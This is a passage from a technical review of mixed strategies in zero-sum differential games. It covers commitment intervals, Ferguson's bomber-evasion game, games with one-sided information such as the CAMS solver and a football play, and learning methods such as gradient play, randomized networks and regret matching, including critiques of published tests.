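For the same game, the generalised Riccati equation is −P' = (δP − 0.1)(γ₂² − 10P/δ) whenever δP > 0.1. The table compares the two for x(0) = 1, T = 1, γ₁ = 30 and γ₂ = 10, which satisfy the capacity condition in every row. (The game has no running cost on the state, whereas Xu and colleagues assume a positive one, but a tiny one would barely change the numbers.)

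| δ | Does player 2 randomise? | Exact value on the grid | Value of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 0.125 | yes | 7.9 | 1.24 |
| 0.2 | yes | 512.5 | 2.00 |

The surrogate is exact in the rows where neither player randomises and badly wrong in the others. With δ = 0.2, player 1's optimal action u = −5x cancels the current state, so the next state is 0.2v. Its mean square can reach 0.04 · 100x² = 4x², so the state's mean square can quadruple in every interval. In the surrogate, player 1 prevents this growth by continuously correcting the effect of the noise. The numbers are consistent with the theorem, because both values are 1 at small δ.

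The surrogate's strategies are no better. In a single interval with δ = 0.2, the surrogate gives P(0) = 1.864, so its strategy for player 1 is u = −18.64 when x = 1. Player 2 can reply with v = −10, which moves the state to −4.73 and gives a payoff of 27.3. Player 1 could have guaranteed the game's value of 2.5 with u = −5.

The exact recursion extends to several dimensions. At each grid time, player 2 again compares the benefit of variance with its cost, and the optimal means solve a system of linear equations. The calculation stays this simple as long as the means fit within the energy limits and the value remains quadratic. *Optimal Mixed Strategies to the Zero-sum Linear Differential Game* also analysed explicitly how the interval's length affects a game with only a terminal cost.

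### The pursuit-evasion test

Xu and colleagues test their method on a two-dimensional chase where each player controls their own acceleration. The state consists of the relative position and relative velocity, and starts at (1, 1, 0.6, 0). The game lasts until T = 10. Q and Q_T are identity matrices, R₁ and R₂ are both 0.1 times the identity, and the energy limits are γ₁ = 30 for the pursuer and γ₂ = 5 for the evader. They simulate 100 paths for each of three commitment intervals, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1.

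In the simulations, the evader's acceleration is visibly random. The pursuer's acceleration also fluctuates, but only because it responds to a random state. The computed value rises with δ, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the evader exploiting the pursuer's longer commitment.

They also compare the distribution of the state in the original game with that in the surrogate. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, is around 0.1, and the means and covariances differ by around 0.01. The differences shrink as the intervals get shorter, and the expected costs also stay close. Some of the measured distance must be sampling error, since two samples of only 100 paths would differ even if they came from the same distribution.

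However, the printed parameters violate the capacity condition. At the final time, P is the identity matrix and the evader's formula gives an acceleration ten times the relative velocity, but the energy limit allows at most five times the length of the state vector. Earlier in the game, the evader's gain is at least 10 for all three intervals. The variance formula can therefore give a negative number when only the relative velocity is nonzero.

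According to the algorithm, this should trigger the numerical fallback. But Xu and colleagues compare the simulated costs with "theoretical LQ game values", which suggests that they used the closed form. Either way, the test does not check the theorem under the conditions that the theorem requires.

Shorter intervals would not solve this problem. Because R₁ = R₂, the players' terms cancel in the classical Riccati equation. With s units of time left, the entry of P for the relative velocity along one axis is then

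1 + s + s² + s³/3,

which is about 444 at the start of the game. The classical strategies would need gains of almost 4,500, far above the limits of 30 and 5.

Xu and colleagues measure the strategy gap by holding one player's strategy on the grid and letting the opponent observe the state continuously. The gaps shrink towards zero as δ decreases, which they take as support for the √δ rate. From δ = 0.1 to δ = 0.06, an error proportional to √δ would fall by 23 per cent and one proportional to δ by 40 per cent. Three intervals and 100 paths are weak evidence for distinguishing these rates.

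The choice of opponent is a more serious weakness. The opponent uses the optimal feedback from the surrogate game, which Xu and colleagues say outperforms every reply on the grid. But that feedback is optimal against a player who also plays optimally, so it may not be the best reply to the strategy under test.

This test can be misleading, as in the one-interval game with x = 1, δ = 0.2 and c = 25. If player 2 always plays v = −5, player 1's optimal action u = −5 gives a payoff of 1, which equals the value of the game, so the test gives a gap of zero. But if player 1 replies with u = 0, the state moves to 0 and the payoff is −0.5, and the true strategy gap is 1.5.

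Apart from the pursuer's own energy limit, the pursuer's best reply takes only one more backward matrix recursion to compute when the evader's mean is a fixed linear function of the state and the covariance is a fixed quadratic function of it. The evader's best reply is harder to compute because the energy limit can bind and make the value of the reply non-quadratic.

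## How are mixed strategies computed when information is late or private?

In the games so far, both players knew the payoff and observed the state at every grid time. A player who sees the state late, or doesn't know what the opponent wants, can't choose an action from the current state alone. The strategy has to use past moves, or a probability for each thing the opponent might know.

### A bomb that takes two moves to fall

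Isaacs suggested the problem of a ship trying to evade a bomber. Ferguson's *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag* describes the discrete version. In each unit of time, the ship must move one step left or right along a line. The bomber watches for as long as they like, then drops their only bomb, which takes two units of time to fall. The ship learns of the bomb only when it lands. The payoff is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, so the ship is player 1, the bomber is player 2, and the value is the probability of a hit.

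If the bomb took one unit of time to fall, the ship would toss a fair coin before every move and the value would be 1/2. With two units, a ship that tosses fair coins returns to its present position half the time, so a bomber who aims there still hits with probability 1/2. The ship does better if it tends to continue in the direction of its last move. Let c be the probability that it does so.

| Position two moves later | Probability | With c = 0.618 |
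|---|---|---|
| Two steps further on | c² | 0.382 |
| Where it is now | 1 − c | 0.382 |
| Two steps back | c(1 − c) | 0.236 |

The largest of these is minimized when c² = 1 − c, which gives c = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. If the ship also tosses a fair coin for its first move, no bomber can hit it with probability above (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. Lester Dubins proved in 1953 that this bound is the value of the game, and Isaacs and Samuel Karlin found the same result independently.

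The bomber has no optimal strategy, but it can get a hit probability as close to 0.382 as desired. Ferguson gives an explicit construction, which is especially simple for 3/8 = 0.375. Let A be the ship's starting position and B its position after one move. The bomber follows this plan as long as the ship keeps switching between A and B.

| Time | Ship's position | Chance of aiming at that position | Chance of aiming two steps ahead of it |
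|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1/12 | – |
| 1 | B | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | A | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | B | 1/6 | 1/6 |

"Ahead" means in the direction of the ship's last move. The seven probabilities add up to 1. If the ship breaks the pattern before the bomber drops the bomb, the bomber restarts the plan from the ship's new position.

Suppose the ship goes from A to B and then continues in the same direction. At time 3 it must be at B or two steps beyond B, and the bomber aimed at each of these points with probability 1/8. The probability that the bomber has dropped the bomb by then is 1/12 + 1/4 = 1/3, so a dropped bomb hits with probability (1/8)/(1/3) = 3/8. Breaking the pattern later gives the same ratio, and a ship that never breaks it does no better.

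The bomber needs a longer plan to come closer to 0.382. A plan that achieved this value exactly would have to multiply the probability of each aim point by 1.618 from each time to the next, forever, and such probabilities cannot add up to 1. The bomber can always gain a little by being willing to wait longer, but must eventually drop the bomb to score a hit. The RAND report *A Game of Aiming and Evasion* also gives an example in which the marksman has no optimal strategy.

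Ferguson's method also covers some other maps. On a hexagonal lattice, where each point has three neighbours, the ship should return with probability 0.172 to the point it has just left and go to each of the other two with probability 0.414. The value is then 0.172. *On Two-Move Prediction Games* (Ling, 1974) gives a general formula for games in which one player predicts the next two terms of a sequence, and uses it to derive the value of the bomber game.

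A bomb that takes three units of time to fall makes the problem much harder. If the ship remembers only its last move, its best strategy is to continue with probability 2/3, which limits the hit probability to 8/27, or about 0.296. Remembering the last two moves lowers this to 0.294. Ferguson shows that the value is at least 0.284 and reports a conjecture that no strategy with finite memory is optimal. Morozov (2017), in *On solution of some multistage game with a lag*, presents a method for a truncated version in which the bomber must attack by a deadline.

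### Guns and guided missiles

Isaacs's ship only has to survive, whereas the moving object in Kumar's *Optimal mixed strategies in a dynamic game* (1980) is also trying to reach a destination while a gun fires at it. Detours make the object harder to hit but delay its arrival. Kumar works through increasingly general problems of this kind, in which both sides need mixed strategies.

A guided missile has a similar delay. Its sensors are noisy, so its computer needs time to detect that the target has turned. Shinar and Forte (1991), in *On the optimal pure strategy sets*, model the last phase of an encounter between a missile and an aircraft as a zero-sum game with imperfect information. The payoff is the probability that a single missile destroys the aircraft. Earlier work had shown that the pilot should randomise, and Shinar and Forte let the missile randomise too, by choosing among several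 guidance laws.

An invented example shows what the missile can gain. Suppose the aircraft can turn early or late, and the missile's two guidance laws have these probabilities of success.

| | Early turn | Late turn |
|---|---|---|
| Law A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Law B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Used alone, law A guarantees a success probability of 0.3 and law B guarantees 0.4. A missile that uses law A with probability 0.4 and law B with probability 0.6 succeeds with probability 0.6 against either turn. The guarantee covers only the manoeuvres in the table, so the designer has to list the right ones.

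*Mixed Strategy Guidance (MSG)* (Shinar, Forte and Kantor, 1992) develops this idea into a design process for radar missiles whose targets can also use electronic countermeasures. *Stochastic Analysis of the Interception of Maneuvering Antisurface Missiles* (Lipman, Shinar and Oshman, 1997) applies it to ship defence and ballistic missile defence. The attacking missile cannot see the interceptor and follows a random sequence of manoeuvres. The interceptor adds a bias to its guidance law.

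Better estimation can help more than randomising. Oshman, Shinar and Avrashi Weizman (2001) give the missile an estimator that compares several models of the target to identify its evasion strategy. In their simulations, this guaranteed a substantially higher probability of success than mixed-strategy guidance did. The invented table suggests why, since a missile that recognised the turn in time could always pick the better law, which would guarantee 0.8 instead of 0.6. A mixed strategy is optimal only for the information the model gives the player, and a better estimator changes that information.

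### Revealing part of a secret

The ship's latest moves stay secret only until the bomber sees them. A player with private information about the payoff can keep it secret much longer, but any action that uses the information may also reveal it.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analysed this problem for repeated games. In their convention, which the next two examples keep, the informed player maximises. One of two payoff tables is chosen with equal probability, and only the informed player learns which. The players then play the game it defines repeatedly. Both see the actions, but the uninformed player does not see the payoffs. The outcome of the game is the long-run average payoff.

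| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The obvious plan, playing top in table 1 and bottom in table 2, reveals the table. The uninformed player then answers with middle in table 1 and left in table 2, for a payoff of 0. Ignoring the secret is no better, because the right column gives an average payoff of 0 across the two tables whichever row the informed player uses.

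Suppose more generally that the uninformed player believes in table 1 with probability p. If the informed player ignores the secret, the value is

u(p) = min{4p, 4(1 − p), |4p − 2|}.

This is 0 at p = 0, 1/2 and 1, but it is 1 at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4. The informed player can reach those two beliefs with a lottery. In table 1, the player commits to playing the top row forever with probability 3/4 and the bottom row forever with probability 1/4. In table 2, these probabilities are swapped. By Bayes' rule, seeing top raises the belief in table 1 from 1/2 to 3/4, and seeing bottom lowers it to 1/4. At belief 3/4, the top row gives average payoffs of 3, 1 and 1 in the three columns, so the informed player gets at least 1. The same holds for the bottom row at belief 1/4. The informed player therefore gets 1 by revealing part of the secret, but 0 by revealing all or none of it.

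A lottery of this kind is called splitting. It moves the belief from p to pᵏ with probability λₖ, and the new beliefs must average out to the old one, so Σ λₖpᵏ = p. The informed player then earns the average of u(pᵏ). The best possible average is the concave hull of u at p, the height of the lowest concave function that is nowhere below u. Once the hull has supplied the points pᵏ and the weights λₖ, the lottery follows from

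Pr(signal k | type i) = λₖ pᵏᵢ / pᵢ,

where a type is one of the things the informed player might know, here the table. In the example, the formula gives (1/2)(3/4)/(1/2) = 3/4 for top in table 1. If the informed player minimises, the convex hull takes the place of the concave one.

### Setting a target for each type

The uninformed player can't simply compute the current belief and reply to it. Bayes' rule gives the right belief only if the informed player uses the expected lottery. Even then, several replies may do equally well, as often happens when a player has to randomise.

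*Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the solution with a zero-sum version of a well-known signalling game. The informed player is tough with probability 1/3 and weak otherwise, and orders beer or quiche. The other player sees the order and decides whether to bully or defer. The informed player receives the following payoffs.

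| | Tough | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, then bully | 2 | −2 |
| Beer, then defer | 1 | 0 |
| Quiche, then bully | 1 | −1 |
| Quiche, then defer | 0 | 2 |

The concave hull implies that a tough player should always order beer, while a weak player should order quiche with probability 3/4 and beer with probability 1/4. Quiche then reveals that the player is weak, and beer raises the uninformed player's belief that the opponent is tough to 2/3. At that belief, bullying and deferring both give the uninformed player an expected loss of 2/3, so the belief does not determine how often to choose each.

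The uninformed player can find its mixed strategy by limiting what each type may earn. Near p = 1/3, where p is the probability that the informed player is tough, the value of the game is the straight line −1 + 5p/2. The limits are the values of this line at p = 1 and p = 0, which are 3/2 for a tough player and −1 for a weak one. To enforce them, the uninformed player bullies with probability 1/2 after beer and always after quiche. A tough player then earns 3/2 from beer and 1 from quiche, and a weak player earns −1 from either. The average of the limits at p = 1/3 is (1/3)(3/2) + (2/3)(−1) = −1/6, which is the value of the game.

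This strategy works whatever the informed player does, because it never relies on a belief. It comes from a dual game, which Bernard De Meyer introduced for repeated games in 1996. In the dual game, the informed player chooses the type instead of leaving it to chance, and the uninformed player tries to minimize the worst deviation from the limits.

### Belief as part of the state

From here on, the informed player is player 1, who minimises as in the rest of the report. There are I types, and type i has probability pᵢ, running cost Lᵢ and terminal cost gᵢ. Both players see the state and each other's controls. Pierre Cardaliaguet proved in 2007 that such a game has a value V(t,x,p) if the Isaacs condition holds, and that this value is convex in the belief p. *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to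 games whose state must stay within certain limits.

The value is convex because player 1 can always split. If V at some belief were higher than the average of its values at two other beliefs around it, player 1 could use a lottery to obtain that lower average. On a time grid with interval δ, the value satisfies approximately

V(t,x,p) = Vexₚ min_u max_v [ δ Σ pᵢLᵢ(x,u,v) + V(t + δ, x + δf(x,u,v), p) ],

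with V(T,x,p) = Σ pᵢgᵢ(x). Vexₚ stands for the convex hull, the largest convex function of p that is nowhere above the expression. The expression itself is the cost to player 1 of hiding the type for one more interval.

Shrinking δ leads to a modified HJI equation. Write H(x,ξ,p) for min_u max_v [ ξ·f + Σ pᵢLᵢ ]. Where the hull changes nothing, player 1 keeps hiding, and ∂V/∂t + H = 0 as usual. Where the hull lowers the expression, player 1 reveals something. There ∂V/∂t + H is at least 0, and V is a straight line along the direction in which the belief splits. For a smooth V, a single equation covers both cases:

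min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x,∇V,p), λ_min(∂²V/∂p²) } = 0,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives in p, for changes that keep the probabilities adding up to 1.

Cardaliaguet's original theorem expresses this through a dual solution. V satisfies one of the two viscosity inequalities at each fixed belief, and its conjugate satisfies the other. The conjugate is the value of the dual game, V*(t,x,p̂) = max_p [ p·p̂ − V(t,x,p) ]. The value that Li and Li obtain without the Isaacs condition is also a dual solution, with the mixed Hamiltonian in place of H.

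A homing game that G. Hexner solved in 1979 shows how the equation works. Player 1 wants to finish closer than player 2 to a target θ, which is −1 or 1 and which only player 1 knows. After some algebra, each player in effect chooses a point to aim at, a₁ or a₂, and the payoff becomes

E ∫ [ d₁(t)(a₁ − θ)² − d₂(t)(a₂ − θ)² ] dt.

The functions d₁ and d₂ measure each player's penalty at time t for aiming at the wrong point. While player 1 hides the target, both players aim at its average position, and the penalty grows at the rate 4p(1 − p)(d₁ − d₂), where p is the probability of one of the targets. Once player 1 reveals the target, both players aim at it and the penalty stops growing.

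Suppose that the game lasts from 0 to 1, that d₁ − d₂ = t − 1/2, and that both targets are equally likely. Revealing the target at the start gives a payoff of 0, and so does hiding it to the end. Player 1 does best by hiding it until t = 1/2, which gives −1/8. For a general belief, the value is

V(t,p) = −2p(1 − p)(1/2 − t)² before t = 1/2, and V = 0 afterwards.

Before t = 1/2, the ordinary HJI equation holds. Afterwards, ∂V/∂t + H = 4p(1 − p)(t − 1/2), which is positive, but the modified equation still holds because V has zero curvature in p. The appendix of the football paper gives only the ordinary equation and adds that V is convex in p, which is not enough after t = 1/2.

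Neither player randomizes in the homing game. At t = 1/2, each type of player 1 turns towards its own target with certainty, and the turn looks random only to player 2. The game is therefore a good test of whether an algorithm finds the right time to reveal private information, but it shows little about whether the algorithm can find the right probabilities.

### One action per possible secret

*Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2025) presents an algorithm based on the convex hull, called CAMS (continuous-action mixed-strategy solver). The amount of computation it needs does not depend on how many actions the players have.

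With I types, the convex hull at any belief needs at most I points. For two types, the belief is a single number, and the hull is either the function itself or a straight line between two of its points. Once the lottery has moved the belief to one of these points, pᵏ, player 1 has nothing more to reveal in that interval. Under the Isaacs condition, the remaining one-shot game has a solution uᵏ in pure actions when δ is small, so player 1 needs only one action per point and never needs to randomise over more than I actions. All types use the same actions but with different probabilities. Without the Isaacs condition, each pᵏ might require its own random mixture, and player 1 might then need more than I actions.

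Let αₖᵢ be the probability that type i chooses uᵏ. At each sampled state and belief, CAMS solves

min over uᵏ, αₖᵢ and max over vᵏ of Σₖ λₖ [ V(t + δ, x + δf(x,uᵏ,vᵏ), pᵏ) + δ Σᵢ pᵏᵢLᵢ(x,uᵏ,vᵏ) ],

where λₖ and pᵏ follow from the αₖᵢ by Bayes' rule. With two types and two-dimensional actions, player 1 has to choose two actions and four probabilities, which makes eight numbers. A grid with 50 levels per dimension would need 2,500 probabilities for each type. CAMS then fits a neural network to the results and uses it as V one interval earlier.

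The disadvantage of the smaller problem is that the expression above is not linear in uᵏ and αₖᵢ, whereas a stage game on a fixed grid of actions is linear in the probabilities. CAMS searches for a solution by following gradients, which can stop at a point that is not optimal.

Player 2's strategy requires a second recursion, for the dual game:

V*(t,x,p̂) = Vex_p̂ min_v max_u V*(t + δ, x + δf(x,u,v), p̂ − δL(x,u,v)),

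with V*(T,x,p̂) = maxᵢ [ p̂ᵢ − gᵢ(x) ]. Since player 1 now minimises, p̂ᵢ is the least that player 2 wants type i to pay. After each interval, player 2 subtracts the cost that type i would already have paid. The targets can be any I numbers, whereas the I probabilities in a belief must add up to 1, so this hull may need one more point and player 2 may need I + 1 actions.

In the football paper, Ghimire and colleagues prove that, for every ε > 0, player 1's strategy is nearly optimal if the interval is short enough, losing at most ε against any reply, including replies that react within an interval. This bounds the strategy gap, not just the error in the value. However, the theorem gives no rate and assumes almost exact solutions to every minimax problem.

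The theorem also needs short intervals because the recursion lets player 2 see uᵏ before choosing vᵏ. This advantage disappears as δ shrinks. For a fixed δ, players who hold their actions over each interval may need to randomise those actions, as in the earlier example x' = u + v, but the algorithm leaves this out.

The amount of computation still grows quickly with the number of time steps. Each backward step can multiply the error of the fitted value by a constant C, and the bound on the computation for K steps contains the factor C²ᴷ. If C were 1.5, this factor would be about 3,300 for ten steps and 430,000 for sixteen. Ghimire and colleagues correct part of the error on a coarser time grid, a technique called multigrid. On one H100 graphics processor, this cut the computing time for the homing game from 27.6 to 10.9 hours with ten steps, and from 46.2 to 17.8 hours with sixteen.

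### What the homing tests found

The homing game has a known solution, so the football paper can compare each computed action with the correct one. In the first test, which has a single time step, the standard methods for finite games use between 16 and 144 actions per player. Their computing time rises with the number of actions, but CAMS's stays the same, even though CAMS had to meet a convergence threshold a hundred times as strict as theirs.

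The second test has four time steps. It compares CAMS with Deep CFR, a learning method for finite games, and with JPSPG, which can handle continuous actions.

| Method | Actions per player | Hours on one A100 processor |
|---|---|---|
| CAMS | continuous | 17 |
| JPSPG | continuous | 24 |
| Deep CFR | 9 | 29 |
| Deep CFR | 16 | 34 |

CAMS came much closer to the correct actions than Deep CFR or JPSPG. Deep CFR was at a disadvantage because its sixteen actions allow only four levels of acceleration in each direction, so even a perfect solution on that grid would differ from the continuous one. JPSPG was not restricted in this way but was still less accurate than CAMS.

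With ten time steps, player 1 should hide the target until time 0.5. In 50 simulated games with the computed strategy, player 1 hid it until time 0.60 on average (with a spread of 0.06), about one time step too long. The remaining error is therefore in when player 1 reveals the target, which is the main decision in this game.

Computing a strategy for a single starting position is much faster. With two types and ten steps, player 1's decisions form a tree with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, so the program can optimise over all of them at once. The computation took five minutes on a laptop and found the known solution.

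### Hiding a football play

The largest application is a simplified American football play with 11 players on each side. Every player has a position and a velocity in the plane, so the state has 88 dimensions. Each team chooses 22 numbers at each of ten time steps. The offence knows whether the play is a run or a throw, while the defence knows only the probability of each. In a run, the running back pushes straight upfield. A throw rewards whichever attacker gets furthest downfield.

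With ten levels for each of the 22 numbers in a team's action, each team would have 10²² actions per step, and the two teams would have 10⁴⁴⁰ possible joint sequences over ten steps. The bound on the number of actions reduces this to 1,024 paths for the offence and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for the defence, and the computation converged in 30 minutes on a laptop. The model replaces collisions with a smooth rule in which players who come close gradually share their velocities and lose control over their acceleration. This keeps the dynamics linear in the teams' actions, so the Isaacs condition holds.

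In the computed solution, the offence hides its choice for 0.5 seconds. Ghimire and colleagues compare this with coaching analyses that put the window at about one second. The two figures agree only loosely, and changes to the model's physics or penalties could easily shift the computed one. Their estimate of the strategy gap falls during the computation, and the teams' movements change little when the teams switch to best replies. Because the problem has 88 dimensions, these replies come from a search that may miss better ones, so the true gap could be larger.

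### Solving the game again during play

Five minutes is too slow for a vehicle that has to correct its plan as it moves. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2026) speeds up the computation for linear dynamics and quadratic costs. If the probabilities αₖᵢ are fixed, the beliefs along every path through the tree are known, and a linear-quadratic game remains at each branch. A backward Riccati recursion solves all of these small games, 2,046 of them for two types and ten steps. The program then computes how the value at the start depends on the αₖᵢ, adjusts these probabilities and repeats the recursion.

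The players do not randomise within a branch, because each small game has a unique saddle point in pure actions. In general, this saddle point exists only if the interval is short enough, as in the previous section, but in the homing game it exists for an interval of any length. Each player's controls move only that player, and the terminal cost is concave in player 2's state, so player 2 never gains from variance in that state.

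The new program solved the ten-step homing game in under a minute and again found the critical time of about 0.5. In a second test, a drone must land in one of two zones while an adversary interferes. Here the best way to reveal the target depends on the state and the belief. Random disturbances affect the adversary's velocity, and the drone either follows its original strategy or re-solves the rest of the game at every step.

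Over 1,600 runs, solving again lowered the drone's cost by 0.105 on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.088 to 0.123. The benefit varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.366. If the differences were roughly normal, solving again would have made the result worse in about 39 per cent of runs.

Each new solution took 71.5 milliseconds on average, which fits within the 100-millisecond time step. But the standard deviation was 59.6 milliseconds. With this average, it could be at most about 45 milliseconds if every solution took less than 100, so some solutions must have arrived too late. A real drone would need a fallback for those steps, such as the next action from its previous plan.

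If disturbances make player 2's observations of player 1's actions noisy, player 1 can no longer choose exactly which beliefs the lottery leads to. The convex-hull recursion then gives only a lower bound on the value, and the football paper leaves a matching upper bound to future work.

Neither of the two recent linear-quadratic methods fully establishes an equilibrium. *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) reduces a similar game to two nested linear-quadratic problems, but the strategies it produces are only candidates for an equilibrium. The fast program of Ghimire and colleagues computes only the informed player's strategy. The uninformed player's dual game benefits less from the linear-quadratic structure because its terminal value is the maximum of several quadratic functions, and so is not quadratic.

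## Can mixed strategies be learned from simulated play?

A learning program starts with arbitrary strategies, simulates the game many times and shifts each player's strategy towards what would have worked better. It needs neither a grid of states nor a formula for the value, so it can handle games far too large for the stage-game algorithm. But following the gradient of the payoff, the simplest way to improve a strategy, often fails when the players must randomise.

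### Why gradient play goes in circles

In matching pennies, let a be player 1's probability of heads minus the probability of tails, and let b be the same difference for player 2. A fair coin has a difference of 0, and player 1's expected payment is ab. If both players continuously follow their gradients, then

a' = −b and b' = a.

The derivative of a² + b² is −2ab + 2ab = 0, so the players' strategies circle around the fair coin at a constant distance. When player 2 favours heads, player 1 shifts towards tails and player 2 follows. Once player 2 favours tails, player 1 shifts back towards heads, and player 2 follows again.

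A computer has to take steps of some size η. If both players step at the same time, each step multiplies a² + b² by 1 + η², and their strategies spiral outwards until a probability reaches 0 or 1. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) explains that each step follows the tangent of the circle and so lands outside it. If the players take turns instead, a² + b² − ηab stays constant, and their strategies keep circling without spiralling outwards.

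The average over a full circle is 0, which is the fair coin. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019), Bailey and Piliouras prove that in games like matching pennies, the average strategies converge to the equilibrium even if the step size never shrinks. Their bound on the strategy gap of the averages is proportional to 1/√N after N steps, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many steps. Averaging is slow in practice too. According to *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025), standard methods need thousands of iterations to come within 0.1 per cent of the equilibrium, even in only seven dimensions. The paper's method finds the equilibrium by solving a system of linear equations.

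Neural networks make averaging harder, because averaging the weights of two networks does not generally average their strategies. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) shows that play can also cycle when the probabilities are nonlinear functions of the trained parameters, and describes spurious equilibria, where training stops even though the strategies are not optimal.

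### Feeding noise into a network

A network that maps each state to one action is a pure strategy, however large it is. In the earlier game x' = (u − v)² with payoff x(T), player 2 gains nothing with such a network if player 1 knows it and copies v. *Learning Mixed Strategies in Trajectory Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2022) uses the static version of this game as a toy model of tag. The pursuer picks u and the evader picks v, both between −1 and 1, and the payoff is (u − v)².

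Gradient play gets stuck here instead of circling. If v starts slightly to the right of u, both players move right until they meet at 1. Both gradients are then zero and the payoff is 0, although the value of the game is 1 and the evader could get 4 by jumping to −1.

Dou, Yan and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Continuous Games through Deep Learning*, randomise a network's output by giving it random numbers as input. The player draws ω uniformly and plays g(ω), where g is the network. For example, if g rises steeply from −1 to 1 at ω = 1/2, the player plays −1 or 1 with probability almost 1/2 each.

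Dou and colleagues compute how much each player's cost would fall after one small gradient step of size λ. They call the sum of these decreases the local regret and train the networks to reduce it by gradient descent. Because both networks minimise the same quantity, the players no longer keep reacting to each other's changes.

The tests use static games, with 100 random instances of each type. In quadratic games with ten-dimensional actions, the average local regret was 0.0038, compared with 0.147 and 2.54 for two methods that look for pure strategies. The improvement was much smaller in Colonel Blotto games, where each player divides a budget among several battlefields. With ten battlefields, the average local regrets were 0.0000036, 0.0000076 and 0.0000059, in the same order. These numbers are tiny partly because local regret is roughly proportional to λ, which was 0.001.

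A small local regret does not imply a small strategy gap. In the toy game of tag, the local regret at u = v = 1 is zero, but the pursuer's strategy gap is 3 and the evader's is 1. Dou and colleagues prove that zero local regret implies an equilibrium if each player's cost is convex. With bounded actions, such a game has a pure equilibrium, so the theorem does not cover games that need randomising. Their convergence theorem covers gradient descent on the functions g themselves, but the program adjusts network weights.

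In *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks*, Martin and Sandholm (2022) add an observation to the network's input so that the player can randomise differently in different situations. Their program also doesn't use the gradient of the payoff. It shifts the network's weights slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, compares the two payoffs, and moves the weights in the direction that gave the better payoff.

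Their experiments show that the number of random inputs matters. In theory one random number is enough, as in Aumann's definition of a mixed strategy, because its digits can be separated to give several. But the function that separates them is extremely discontinuous, and only a very large network can approximate it. A smooth function of one number traces a curve, which has zero area in a two-dimensional action space.

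In a Blotto game with three battlefields, a player has two free choices, because the budget fixes the third. One random input did only slightly better than none, while two or more worked well. In an auction of three chopsticks, the bids are three-dimensional, but the known equilibrium lies on the two-dimensional surface of a tetrahedron, and two random inputs were enough.

All these games are static. Martin and Sandholm estimate the sum of the players' strategy gaps by trying every reply on a grid, with 231 allocations for Blotto and 100 actions for the single-item auctions. This search can miss a better reply between grid points, but it is a much stronger test than local regret. They rely on convergence theorems for games that have a potential or are strictly monotone, a class that excludes matching pennies. These theorems do not show in general that a network's weights converge to a mixed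 equilibrium.

### Choosing among learned paths

Peters and colleagues apply learning to moving vehicles. Instead of a distribution over all possible paths, each player has a short list of candidate paths and a probability for each. The method, which they call lifting, works as follows:

1. A network takes both players' initial states and proposes several reference paths or controls for each player.
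2. An optimiser turns each proposal into a path that obeys the dynamics, speed limits and walls.
3. The program computes the payoff for every pair of paths, which gives a matrix game.
4. It solves the matrix game for the probabilities.
5. It works out how the payoff would change if the proposals changed, and both players adjust their networks by gradient steps.

In the toy game of tag, two candidate actions per player are enough to reach the mixed equilibrium, which gradient play with single actions does not reach. The evader's candidates move to −1 and 1, and the pursuer's move towards 0.

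The full experiments use a discrete-time game of tag in a pentagon, with a 20-step horizon. Each player controls a two-dimensional acceleration. The pursuer minimises the payoff, which is the average distance between the players, adjusted for control effort. In one test the evader had 20 fixed candidate paths, and a pursuer with two learned paths did better than one with 20 random paths. A tournament then compared lifted strategies with pure ones.

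| Pursuer | Evader | Payoff with fixed plans | Payoff with new plans every 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed | mixed | 1.577 | 1.360 |
| mixed | pure | 1.502 | 1.289 |
| pure | mixed | 1.672 | 1.463 |
| pure | pure | 1.370 | 0.903 |

The evader does better by mixing, whether or not the pursuer mixes. The pursuer does better by mixing if the evader also mixes, but worse if the evader plays a pure strategy. Training took less than three minutes on a laptop, and computing a new strategy then took 2 milliseconds.

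The tournament does not measure the strategy gap, because neither opponent tries to find the best reply to the strategy under test. Peters and colleagues could have estimated that reply by solving an ordinary path-planning problem, although an optimiser might find only a local solution. They also assume without proof that training converges.

Although the players replan every 9 steps, their strategies remain open-loop, because each matrix game assumes that they will follow their paths for all 20 steps. *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (2025) also treats a whole trajectory as one decision, but it allows any probability distribution over trajectories, not only distributions over a short list of them.

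### Regret matching at every state

Liao, Wei and Lai (2020), in *Recursive Regret Matching*, put a true differential game on a grid. They work backwards through the stage games, as in the direct algorithm described earlier, but solve each one by simulated play instead of a linear program.

For each stage game, the program plays the same payoff table many times. After each play, it computes the regret of every action, which is how much better that action would have done than the one the player chose. For example, if both players show heads in matching pennies, player 1 pays 1 but would have received 1 by showing tails, so the regret for tails is 2. The program adds up each action's regrets and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to these totals, ignoring negative ones. The strategies may keep changing, but their averages converge to an equilibrium of the table.

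During the game, the player uses a rolling horizon. Every 0.02 units of time, the player looks ahead by one full unit, draws an action from the solution for the current state and holds it until the next draw.

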